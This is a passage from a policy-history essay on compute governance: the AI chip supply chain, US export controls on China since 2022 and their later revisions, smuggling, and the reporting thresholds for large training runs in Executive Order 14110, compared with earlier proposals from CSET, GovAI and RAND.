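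The table combines CSET's findings with later figures from Sastry and colleagues. Their dates differ, so the table shows where control lay but not the exact position in any one year.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | US firms | Dominant; Chinese designers depend on them | CSET |
| Design of AI chips for data centres | Nvidia (United States) | Over 90% of the market | Sastry and colleagues |
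| Contract manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | About 90% and 10% in 2020 | Sastry and colleagues |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Only maker | Sastry and colleagues |
| Chipmaking equipment as a whole | Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands | 47%, 30% and just over 17% | Matheny |
| Cloud computing outside China | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Dominant | Sastry and colleagues |

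CSET's purpose also differed from that of the 2018 misuse report, which was concerned with locating all the hardware, while CSET wanted to identify the hardware China could not make. Matheny's letter warned of the risks if democracies lost their lead in AI, and a summary of CSET's early studies describes China's continued reliance on democracies for advanced chips as a strategic interest.

This research soon reached Oxford, so by 2021 ideas about hardware were moving in both directions. Khan co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a GovAI report that reviewed the legal powers the US government could use to shape AI. The report classed chips as an AI technology and described an extension of US export controls as likely, but it made no recommendations.

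### Falling costs and DeepSeek

The main objection to the first premise is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an "access effect", which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", which lets everyone get better performance from the compute they have, including the companies that already have the most.

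An invented example shows how both can happen at once. A leading company trains with 100 units of compute and a small rival with 10. Efficiency doubles every year, and so does the leader's spending, while the rival's spending stays flat. After four years, the rival's 10 units are equivalent to 160 at the start, so it can build what only the leader could build then. The leader has 16 times the compute and 16 times the efficiency, equivalent to 25,600 units, so its advantage over the rival has grown from 10 times to 160 times.

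This objection is more damaging to the Oxford authors' aim of preventing misuse than to CSET's aim of keeping democracies ahead. A government worried about a rival army needs to keep its lead, and control over chips can preserve that. But somebody who wants to use a model to design a pathogen needs only a fixed level of ability, which the small company has now reached. For misuse, control over compute mainly delays the spread of an ability so that defences can be prepared.

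The Chinese company DeepSeek made the objection famous in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. V3 used only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each fragment of text and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. By the rule of six operations per weight used per fragment, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the American reporting threshold.

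DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, and the run used 2,048 Nvidia chips, so the company still depended on the chip supply chain. A company with 50 times as many chips could copy the same methods. Those methods pose a harder problem for rules that use a fixed number of operations to identify dangerous models. Sastry and colleagues had already accepted that governments would have to revise such thresholds as algorithms improved, and that some specialised models might be dangerous with very little compute.

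Defenders of the premise reply that leading companies still behave as if compute were decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), published two months after R1, calls compute the most robust tracker of AI capabilities and proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. Compute was just under 30 per cent of OpenAI's costs in 2017, according to Khan's brief. Hardware costs for leading AI supercomputers have also doubled almost every year since 2019.

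These figures are strong evidence that staying at the frontier takes a great deal of compute, but they do not show that reaching last year's frontier does, because AI developers keep getting more from the same number of operations. The comparison with uranium is weak for the same reason, since bomb designers cannot keep halving the uranium they need.

### Hidden chips and scattered training

Sastry and colleagues conceded that developers might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that satellite images cannot show what its chips are computing. They also wrote that spreading training across many sites would make it harder to detect. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. This showed that the method could work, but the run took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the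 reporting threshold, so it did not show that the method would work at the largest scale.

Scattering the chips does not reduce the number a developer has to buy. A regulator who could no longer find one enormous building could still look for 20,000 chips in sales records, but would depend more on the suppliers' cooperation. A developer would attract less attention by training for longer than by scattering the chips, since half as many chips can do the same training in twice the time. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that larger numbers of chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 33 per cent and better chips for 27 per cent.

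Some researchers therefore propose that the chips themselves report how their owners use them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that today's AI chips already have much of the necessary circuitry, but that nobody has shown such monitoring to work at scale and that a well-resourced attacker could compromise some versions. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that an agreement between states could fail even if nobody defeated the monitoring. If either side suspected that the other could cheat, both might have to switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm it.

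Efficiency gains also make monitoring more intrusive. Sastry and colleagues wanted to exempt small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends monitoring only the riskiest chips. But it acknowledges that dangerous models may one day be trainable on cheaper hardware, which would increase the number of chips to monitor. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) goes much further and includes limits on sales of personal computers and gaming chips among its options. With such limits, a rule that began with a few hundred data centres would affect ordinary households and be far harder to defend.

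### Running models instead of training them

Most of the argument is about training, but most AI compute already goes to inference, or running finished models. Sastry and colleagues cite Google's estimate that 60 per cent of the energy it used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021 went to inference, and estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference makes up 80 to 90 per cent of the workload. Training still needs far more compute than any single use of a model.

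Inference compute can also substitute for training compute. A small model that produces many candidate answers and picks the best can match a larger one that answers once. R1 does something related, writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The size of the training run is therefore a less reliable measure of what a model can do, because its ability also depends on how much compute the user uses to run it.

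Defenders of this approach reply that inference needs chips too. Serving millions of people takes thousands of chips in large data centres, so a government that can track the chips can find the largest deployments. The government would miss a criminal running one stolen copy on a few dozen chips. Sastry and colleagues accept this, which is one reason they also want rules on training.

More inference also means that rival states would give up more by agreeing to mutual restraint. When most chips serve paying customers, switching them off to satisfy foreign inspectors would interrupt much of the AI industry's business as well as the dangerous research. Inspectors would need a reliable way to tell training from inference without seeing everything the chips do.

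### How long a few firms will control supply

The premise about suppliers is the best supported. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members of Congress, names only TSMC and Samsung as able to manufacture the leading AI chips. ASML's lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new competitor could not appear quickly.

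However, Khan warned in a 2020 brief that the advantage might be temporary. He estimated that the United States and its allies, by acting together, could keep China from making state-of-the-art AI chips, which he defined as those with transistors of 16 nanometres or smaller, for at least a decade. By 2023, as Sastry and colleagues record, a Chinese manufacturer had made a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones. The forecast assumed strict controls that did not yet exist and concerned AI chips, not phone chips, so the Huawei chip does not refute it. Before the forecast, in April 2020, CSET had reported that a Chinese firm had recently gained a small amount of factory capacity advanced enough for state-of-the-art AI chips. The 7-nanometre chip showed that Chinese manufacturing had kept improving since then.

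Critics of the American controls fear that the controls hastened this progress by guaranteeing Chinese firms a market at home, much as Matheny warned in 2019. Others reply that China was trying to make its own advanced chips long before the controls began.

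## Chip export controls and the focus on China

The controls these critics have in mind began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on advanced chips and the machines that make them. The rule covered all of China, whereas earlier American controls had mostly named individual Chinese companies and laboratories.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

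The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip reached both of two limits. The first was exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. The second was a score of 4,800 for computing speed. The Bureau calculated this score by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800.

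Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, scored just under 5,000 on arithmetic and exactly 600 on data exchange. Together, the two limits cover chips suited to AI training, in which thousands of chips have to work together. Applications to sell such chips, even to civilian buyers, faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse them unless there was a strong reason to approve.

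Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so controlling only shipments from the United States would have missed them. The Bureau therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. It wrote one new version for advanced chips and another for supercomputers. It also widened an older version to cover 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, the government's register of foreign bodies subject to special licence requirements. The 28 included seven national supercomputing centres and the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii.

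A separate clause required a licence for many parts, including less powerful chips, if the seller knew the parts would go into a Chinese supercomputer. The Bureau defined a supercomputer by its speed and its size, which could be at most 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of two or three houses.

The rule also restricted the tools for making chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release from the same day, lists the covered factories as those making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or either of two kinds of advanced memory chip. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while officials would decide case by case on those for factories in China owned by foreign multinationals.

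American citizens, residents and companies also needed a licence to help the restricted factories, even if their work involved no American goods. This mattered because toolmakers' engineers install and service the factories' machines. The controls on tools took effect at once, those on people five days later, and those on chips and supercomputers on 21 October.

Greg Allen, a former Pentagon AI official at the think tank CSIS, explained to a congressional commission why the rule covered so much. In his testimony, *China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, he said that each part of the rule blocks a way around another. If China cannot buy the chips, it may design its own, so the rule restricts design software. The rule also restricts the machines China would need to make those chips and the American components it would need to build the machines.

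The Bureau gave military and human-rights grounds for the chip controls. It wrote that the Chinese state used advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous weapons, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens.

Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a different reason. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (2022), he said that the United States had followed a "sliding scale", content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He added that the year's sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces. A client note from the law firm Covington, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced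 Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), treats the rule as the approach Sullivan had previewed.

These two purposes would normally lead to different rules. A government worried only about the Chinese army could let civilian companies keep buying. The Bureau argued that China deliberately merges its civilian and military industries, so a seller often cannot tell where a product will end up. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published four months before the rule, supports this argument. It identified 97 AI chips the Chinese military had bought and found that probably none had required a licence. None of the seven suppliers was on an American control list.

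But 97 chips is a small number, even if the military bought others that the researchers did not find. An army can probably get a few dozen chips from smugglers despite a ban, but a company that needs 20,000 will find that much harder. A ban on sales to all Chinese buyers therefore holds back China's AI industry more than it deprives the army of chips, which fits Sullivan's purpose better than the Bureau's.

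### What CSET had recommended

CSET had pressed for controls on chipmaking tools since Matheny's letter of January 2019, but its advice on the chips themselves was much more cautious. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) recommended that the United States and its allies first slow the construction of Chinese chip factories by withholding tools and materials. If that failed, they should try to slow Chinese chip design. They should restrict finished chips only if one of these steps kept China dependent on imports, and then only for dangerous uses.

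| Subject | CSET's advice, 2019–2021 | Rule of October 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for Chinese-owned factories | Refuse licences by default | Presumption of denial | Match |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt them on conditions | Case-by-case decisions | Close match |
| Cut-off for processor factories | Preferably 28 or 16 nanometres | 16 or 14 nanometres | Match |
| Servicing of tools | Control technical data, to stop repairs | Licence for any American who helps | Same aim, stronger tool |
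| Allies | Act together, avoid broad controls by one country | United States acted alone after consulting allies | Difference |
| Finished AI chips | Not yet (Flynn), then only for dangerous uses (Khan) | Every buyer in China | Difference |
| Supercomputers | Deny chips to supercomputing bodies | Licence for parts bound for supercomputers | Match |
| Chips that foreign factories make with American technology | Use American law abroad sparingly | Used for advanced chips, supercomputers and 28 organisations | Same tool, wider use |
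| Cloud computing | Check the identity of large customers | No provision | Gap |
| Sales of AI chips | Report buyers and quantities | No provision | Gap |

The first two rows are the best evidence of influence. Khan had complained that case-by-case licensing achieved little because officials usually approved applications, and had proposed refusing licences by default while exempting foreign-owned factories. The rule included both proposals. The 16-nanometre line is weaker evidence because the department had already used it before. StorageNewsletter's *US Department of Commerce Again Imposes Restrictions on China* recounts that the department applied it to American toolmakers after placing SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, on the Entity List in 2020.

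The rule went against CSET's published advice on finished chips. Khan wanted to let Chinese companies keep buying chips for peaceful purposes, partly because a broad ban could severely and irreparably harm the American chip industry. China spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips and only about $15 billion on subsidies to its own industry, so continued sales would help American companies stay ahead.

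Flynn wanted controls on tools to come first, and wrote that the ban on selling Intel's supercomputer processors to China had given Chinese chip designers experience and hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2022, the controls on tools came first, but only by two weeks.

By the time of the rule, Khan had left CSET and was probably at the White House. The published record does not show whether he had changed his position or others had overruled it. CSET's work had also changed. *Silicon Twist* compared pursuing individual military suppliers to "whack-a-mole", which is an argument against the targeted controls Khan had favoured a year earlier.

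The last row of the table matters most for the Oxford connection. In a short passage labelled an AI governance proposal, Khan suggested that exporters report who bought AI chips in countries of concern, and how many. Governments could then restrict anyone who developed AI so unsafely that others might cut corners to keep up. The proposal resembles the 2018 misuse report's idea of a database of computing hardware and has a similar purpose. But Khan's version covered only countries of concern, and the government left it out of the rule.

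### The 2023 revision and the AI Diffusion Framework

Companies soon designed chips to fit the limits. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the data-exchange test and judged chips by their total arithmetic performance and their performance per unit of chip area. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, notes that the revision also added technologies to the control lists.

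The revision came out the same month Matheny told RAND staff that their analyses had "informed new export controls", so he was almost certainly referring to it. If so, RAND helped correct the chip rule, though he did not say which changes it had suggested. Nvidia adapted again with the H20, a chip with modest processing speed but very fast memory, which suits it to running trained models.

In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Framework, which divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, China and other adversaries could not buy them, and everyone else faced limits. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes one exception for the middle group, which let a company import the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. There was no limit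 for the country as a whole, so smugglers could multiply the allowance by setting up shell companies, which might cost only a few thousand dollars each. The framework also restricted the export of some model weights.

This rule came closest of all the American chip rules to the global oversight that Oxford researchers had discussed, because it gave Washington a say in where most of the world's large AI data centres could be built. However, its main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. Lennart Heim of RAND published a guide to the framework that month, with a subtitle about whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. That question concerns American influence, and dangerous models only indirectly. Because the guide came out after the framework, it is not evidence that RAND shaped the policy.

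### From misuse in general to China in particular

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, wrote *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which the Cairo Review published in its Spring/Summer 2025 issue. This attribution is inferred from the essay's mention of another article on the AI race, co-written with the entrepreneur Alvin Graylin. That article is *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (2025), by Graylin and Triolo.

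Triolo traces the controls to compute governance and to the belief that the United States should exploit chokepoints in technology supply chains. He traces compute governance back to Bostrom's paper on openness and the 2018 misuse report. He writes that in 2021 and 2022 the early concern with misuse in general "morphed into a focus on China in particular". He says former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department heavily influenced Sullivan.

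He thinks the original worry about terrorists and other malicious groups is reasonable, but that redirecting it against China was a mistake. He argues that the leading Chinese AI companies are civilian and have few or no links to the army. He adds that the official case depends on supercomputers that could model weapons, while China's most advanced AI work is happening elsewhere.

The texts largely support his claim about the change. The 2018 report covered misuse by anyone, whereas the 2022 rule restricts only China's access to chips and does not limit what American companies can train. The rule's purpose, if Sullivan's speech is a fair guide, is to keep a lead over China. Chip control remained the instrument but the target and purpose changed, so by the test of instrument, target and purpose, the idea was reframed.

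Even that may overstate the Oxford connection. The 2018 report called for a record of who had computing power, while the rule denied chips to buyers in one country. The instrument survived only if it is defined broadly as control over chips, because the rule did not include a register of computing hardware.

Triolo's dates are less convincing, because the focus on China began before 2021. Matheny's 2019 letter was already about keeping democracies ahead of China, and in December 2019 Khan published the CSET paper *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies*. Few people seem to have started with misuse in general and then turned to China. CSET more likely began with its own question about national power and found that Oxford's interest in hardware helped to answer it.

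His claim about former CSET staff has some support. The Washington Examiner notes that the news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports. But the essay cites no documents showing what those staff told Sullivan.

Defenders of the controls could answer that focusing on China was not a mistake, because a powerful authoritarian government is the most dangerous misuser of AI. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) warns that AI could let such a government track and coerce individuals more closely than any twentieth-century tyrant could. Khan also wanted to prevent arms races and human rights abuses, so misuse remained part of CSET's reasoning. This is a good argument for including China among the targets, but it does not explain why a policy against misuse would target only China.

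### The older American controls

The controls also have American origins that owe little or nothing to Oxford. In February 2015, before Bostrom's paper on openness and four years before CSET opened, Commerce put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List. Officials believed that its supercomputers, which contained American processors, were helping with work on nuclear explosives. Commerce added five more supercomputing organisations in 2019 and seven in April 2021. The background section of the 2022 rule cites these listings and an intelligence assessment of China's nuclear arsenal, but no work from a university or think tank. Officials rarely cite such work in trade rules, so its absence proves little, but the 2015 listing shows that they were already concerned about weapons.

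The first Trump administration developed the legal method. In 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule so that factories anywhere in the world needed a licence to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei with American equipment. TSMC complied, which Khan cited as proof that the method worked, since no advanced factory could run without American machines. In the same year, the administration restricted sales of American chipmaking tools to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC by adding it to the Entity List. The officials who wrote the 2022 rule could therefore extend to all of China the kind of controls their predecessors had applied to individual companies.

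The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is a less independent source than it looks, because Matheny was a member and had recommended controls on chipmaking tools in his 2019 letter. Abdelhady (2020), in *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*, reports that the commission favoured targeted controls on the same tools, preferably together with the Netherlands and Japan. Its final report in March 2021 added the goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. The commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hosted Sullivan's speech. In that speech, Sullivan went beyond the commission's goal by saying that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough.

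Experts wholly outside the Oxford network are also hard to find. Allen came to the subject through the Pentagon and spent years meeting Chinese officials, but he also co-wrote the 2018 misuse report with 25 others. The clearest independent source is the group of officials who imposed the Huawei and SMIC measures before CSET's staff entered the White House.

Without Oxford or CSET, the United States would probably still have tightened its controls on Chinese chips. It had the legal tools, a long-standing worry about weapons and a growing rivalry with China. It is less likely that the controls would have focused on AI. Earlier measures covered supercomputers, telephone equipment and particular companies, while the 2022 limits targeted the chips that developers used to train large models. CSET staff had written about the importance of those chips and then went to work in the offices that coordinated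 the policy.

### Sales to China since 2025

The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the legal basis was the 2022 supercomputer clause, which could apply to chips below the performance limits. In July the administration allowed H20 sales, and in December it approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, the Blackwell series.

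*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the terms that BIS set on 13 January 2026. Officials now decide on H200 licences case by case. A seller must certify that its exports will not delay American orders and that shipments to China will stay below half of those to American customers. It must also identify the chips' users, including remote users. The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan, so that the US government can collect a 25 per cent tariff.

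These terms bring back the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected, because China may now buy chips that are good but not the best. They are also closer than the 2022 rule was to Khan's 2021 advice, which tolerated commercial sales and included checks on customers. But Khan would have kept firm controls on the tools first. Feith complains that China still buys enormous quantities of them from Japan, the Netherlands and the foreign operations of American companies.

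Some researchers estimate that the new policy would let China buy nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make in 2026. As of April, none had arrived. Beijing may be holding them back to protect Huawei's sales. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has approved some imports only on the condition that buyers also purchase Chinese chips. If the policy was meant to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware, the Chinese government has been able to frustrate that aim.

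The Diffusion Framework had absorbed an earlier restriction on sales to Chinese companies outside China. The administration stopped enforcing the framework in May 2025 without replacing it. Feith concludes that Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore could then buy servers full of Blackwell chips. The framework's critics probably did not intend this, and President Trump had repeatedly said that Chinese buyers would get no Blackwell chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS announced that such sales did require a licence.

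Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres without importing anything. Khan pointed out this gap in 2021 and suggested that cloud companies check the identity of their largest customers. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring cloud computing under export law, and in June 2026 Feith was urging the Senate to pass it too.

It would be hard to enforce because a customer could split a large job among ten smaller clusters. A rule meant to catch the whole job might need a threshold one-tenth as high, and cloud companies would then have to look more closely at universities and start-ups that were doing nothing wrong. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted replied that a well-chosen threshold could still spare most customers, because the largest training runs use far more computing power than ordinary research.

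Other bills before Congress in June 2026 would limit sales of the best chips to adversaries, press allies to restrict chipmaking tools, and require chips to carry security features that help detect smuggling. Nvidia has developed software that can identify the country some of its chips are in. Early versions of such technology can locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to raise suspicion but may be of little use near a border.

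### Smuggling and the effects of the controls

Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over an alleged scheme to move $2.5 billion of servers to China through Malaysia.

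The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was badly equipped to enforce the controls. Allen and his colleagues found that its analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel spreadsheets, and that the government databases they used crashed routinely. Former officials told them that a foreign military could set up a shell company in days, while investigators might take years to expose it. Allen's group recommended giving BIS an extra $44.6 million a year, which was small compared with the value of the trade it was supposed to police.

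Feith nevertheless argues that the controls work. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and may be 17 times as powerful by 2027. IFP estimates that Huawei will produce only 1 or 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that they are short of chips. Feith adds that smuggling on this scale is a sign that the controls are limiting China's supply of chips.

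Much of this evidence concerns China's ability to make chips, so it supports the controls on tools more than the ban on sales. Feith's clearest example of success is the Dutch restriction on the most advanced lithography machines, which dates from 2019, three years before the American rule. The shortages are better evidence for the ban on sales, although executives in other countries also complain that they need more chips.

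Triolo believes that the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and provoked China to restrict exports of critical minerals. Feith answers the charge that they also sped up China's own chipmaking by saying that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without any comparable American controls. But China's drive for self-sufficiency succeeded in those industries, which is a reason to be cautious about how long the American lead in chips will last.

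Whether the controls have worked depends on their purpose, which Tang and Tran found the government had not settled. The government might want to cap what China can build, slow China down, or influence how its AI industry develops. DeepSeek's R1 showed that any cap was higher than the level the best American models had reached a few months earlier. The shortage of chips suggests that the controls have had some success in slowing China down, which is a more modest aim. Nobody has measured how much, because that would require knowing what Chinese companies would have built with all the chips they wanted.

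## Reporting large training runs to the government

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 revived the idea of a record of computing hardware, which the 2022 chip rule had left out, and applied it to American companies. The order told AI developers to inform the government about their largest training runs, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Researchers at GovAI and elsewhere call this kind of knowledge "visibility", and a government can have it without the power to stop a training run.

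### From tracking hardware to tracking training runs

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, asked for something similar in March 2023, four months before GovAI's best-known paper on the subject. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), he gave the Senate's homeland security committee eight recommendations. One was to treat powerful AI hardware as critical infrastructure that an enemy could steal or subvert, and to consider requirements for tracking where it went and how it was used. He did not suggest a threshold or a penalty.

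The idea was at least five years old by then. The 2018 misuse report had suggested a database of the world's computing resources. In January 2021, while Matheny still ran CSET, Khan had proposed that exporters report their sales of AI chips to countries of concern. Matheny did not limit his version to those countries, which brought it closer to the 2018 idea. He argued for it mostly on security grounds, citing new cyber weapons, engineered pathogens and China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

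The next month Luke Muehlhauser, who had recommended Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND, published a personal list of policies, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023). He proposed that the government track advanced chips and require a licence from anyone who gathered them in large numbers or developed a frontier model. Otherwise, developers could evade all the other rules by training on undeclared chips. He wrote that none of the ideas was original and that experts had begun drafting the details of most of them. Two days later Jeff Alstott of RAND sent his own unpublished licensing proposal to the Omidyar Network. Several people who knew one another were evidently working on the same ideas that spring, so it is hard to credit any one institution with them.

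GovAI contributed a fuller argument for why the government needed to know about large training runs. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was published on 6 July. Its 24 authors came from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Cambridge and elsewhere, with Markus Anderljung of GovAI listed first. The paper describes three difficulties: a model can acquire dangerous abilities that its developer did not predict, its safeguards can fail after release, and its abilities can spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. Because thieves can take a model before its release, a regulator who first hears of it on release day may be too late.

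The paper gave four ways to find out sooner: voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits, and legal protection for employees who reveal safety problems. Anderljung and colleagues compared compulsory reports to the financial statements that publicly traded companies must file. They also warned that a government file on the most powerful models would be worth stealing, so officials should collect only what they needed and share it with few people.

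Besides visibility, the paper called for safety standards and some means of enforcing them. The reports would help regulators write the standards and check whether companies followed them.

On 19 September, Alstott (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* that effective oversight would require "visibility into the full AI development lifecycle", from hardware through training to release. GovAI's July paper had similarly called for regulation throughout the "frontier AI lifecycle", and Alstott also spoke of "frontier models". But Alstott put more emphasis on national security. The GovAI paper has "public safety" in its subtitle and mentions global security in passing, while Alstott mentioned public safety but said that oversight of each stage was necessary "to ensure our national security". RAND was therefore already presenting the idea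 as a security measure before the White House adopted it.

### What the order required

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) followed six weeks later. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

One group was companies that were developing, or showed that they intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a powerful general model that could threaten security. They had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make it do harm. Until the government had its own testing guidance, companies had to report any tests they had done of whether the model could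 help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The order required Commerce to set the technical thresholds and update them regularly. Until Commerce set them, the reporting rules covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also covered computing clusters whose machines were in one data centre, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

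Section 4.2 gave the government visibility into large training runs, but without the standards and enforcement that GovAI had proposed alongside it. It did not let Commerce stop a training run, refuse permission for one or demand better safeguards.

### How large the thresholds are

A cluster exactly at the order's limit performs 10^20 operations a second, so it needs about 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations. Alstott had proposed a lower cluster limit of 10,000 advanced chips. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 10,000 of them can perform about 10^19 a second and need about 116 days to reach the same total.

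Both figures hold only if the chips always run at peak speed, which never happens. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic's Jack Clark assumes that a well-run H100 cluster reaches 40 per cent of peak. At that rate the times grow to about 29 and 289 days.

| Cluster | Peak operations a second | Time to 10^26 at peak | Time at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s (Alstott's limit) | 10^19 | 116 days | 289 days |
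| 50,000 H100s | 5 × 10^19 | 23 days | 58 days |
| 100,000 H100s (the order's limit) | 10^20 | 11.6 days | 29 days |

Under RAND's limit, the government would therefore have learned of clusters a tenth as powerful. Under the order, the owner of 50,000 chips could train a reportable model in two months without having to report the cluster. The government would then depend on the developer's own report of the training run, with no list of machines to check it against.

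The order also left some room for argument about the limit because it did not specify how precise the operations had to be. An H100 performs about twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 chips would reach 10^20 at that precision.

Clark also estimates the cost of reaching the model threshold. On H100s using 8-bit numbers, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Adding 50% for bugs and failed runs brings the total to $104 million. On older A100s, the same number of operations would cost $119 million before that allowance. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, or about $10 million by the same method, and Clark predicted that it would cover far more companies than its drafters expected. Probably few companies had spent $100 million on one run when the American order appeared, so it burdened only a handful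 of rich ones.

### Senator Cruz's claim

In a September 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. He supported this only by telling readers, in a footnote, to compare the two documents. The table shows that comparison.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Captured? |
|---|---|---|
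| Report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check the identity of anyone who may be training a powerful model on them | Required reports at about ten times that size; set no security standard for clusters; planned reports and checks on foreign customers only | Partly |
| Make developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft and leaks | Made developers describe their protections; set no minimum | Partly |
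| Have independent assessors review frontier models, and hold back unsafe ones | Made developers report their own test results | No |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | No equivalent | No |
| Require sellers of gene-synthesis services and machines to know their customers | Guidance on screening customers, backed by conditions on federal research money | Partly |
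| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length | Guidance on screening, backed by the same conditions; set no length | Partly |

Cruz is right that the order dealt with nearly all of Alstott's subjects, but it adopted none of the recommendations in full and left out the safe harbour. The closest provision was an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, which could recommend ways to respond to incidents but could not protect a company that admitted to one. The kind of safe harbour Muehlhauser had proposed in April, an exemption from competition law for companies that cooperate on safety, would have needed an act of Congress.

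The largest change is that proposed duties to act became duties to report. Alstott wanted developers to keep their models secure, but a company with poor security could comply with the order by describing it accurately. That might still have done some good, since a company may hesitate to tell the government that it has left a dangerous model unguarded, but the order itself would not have required a company that admitted this to improve its security.

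### RAND's part in the drafting

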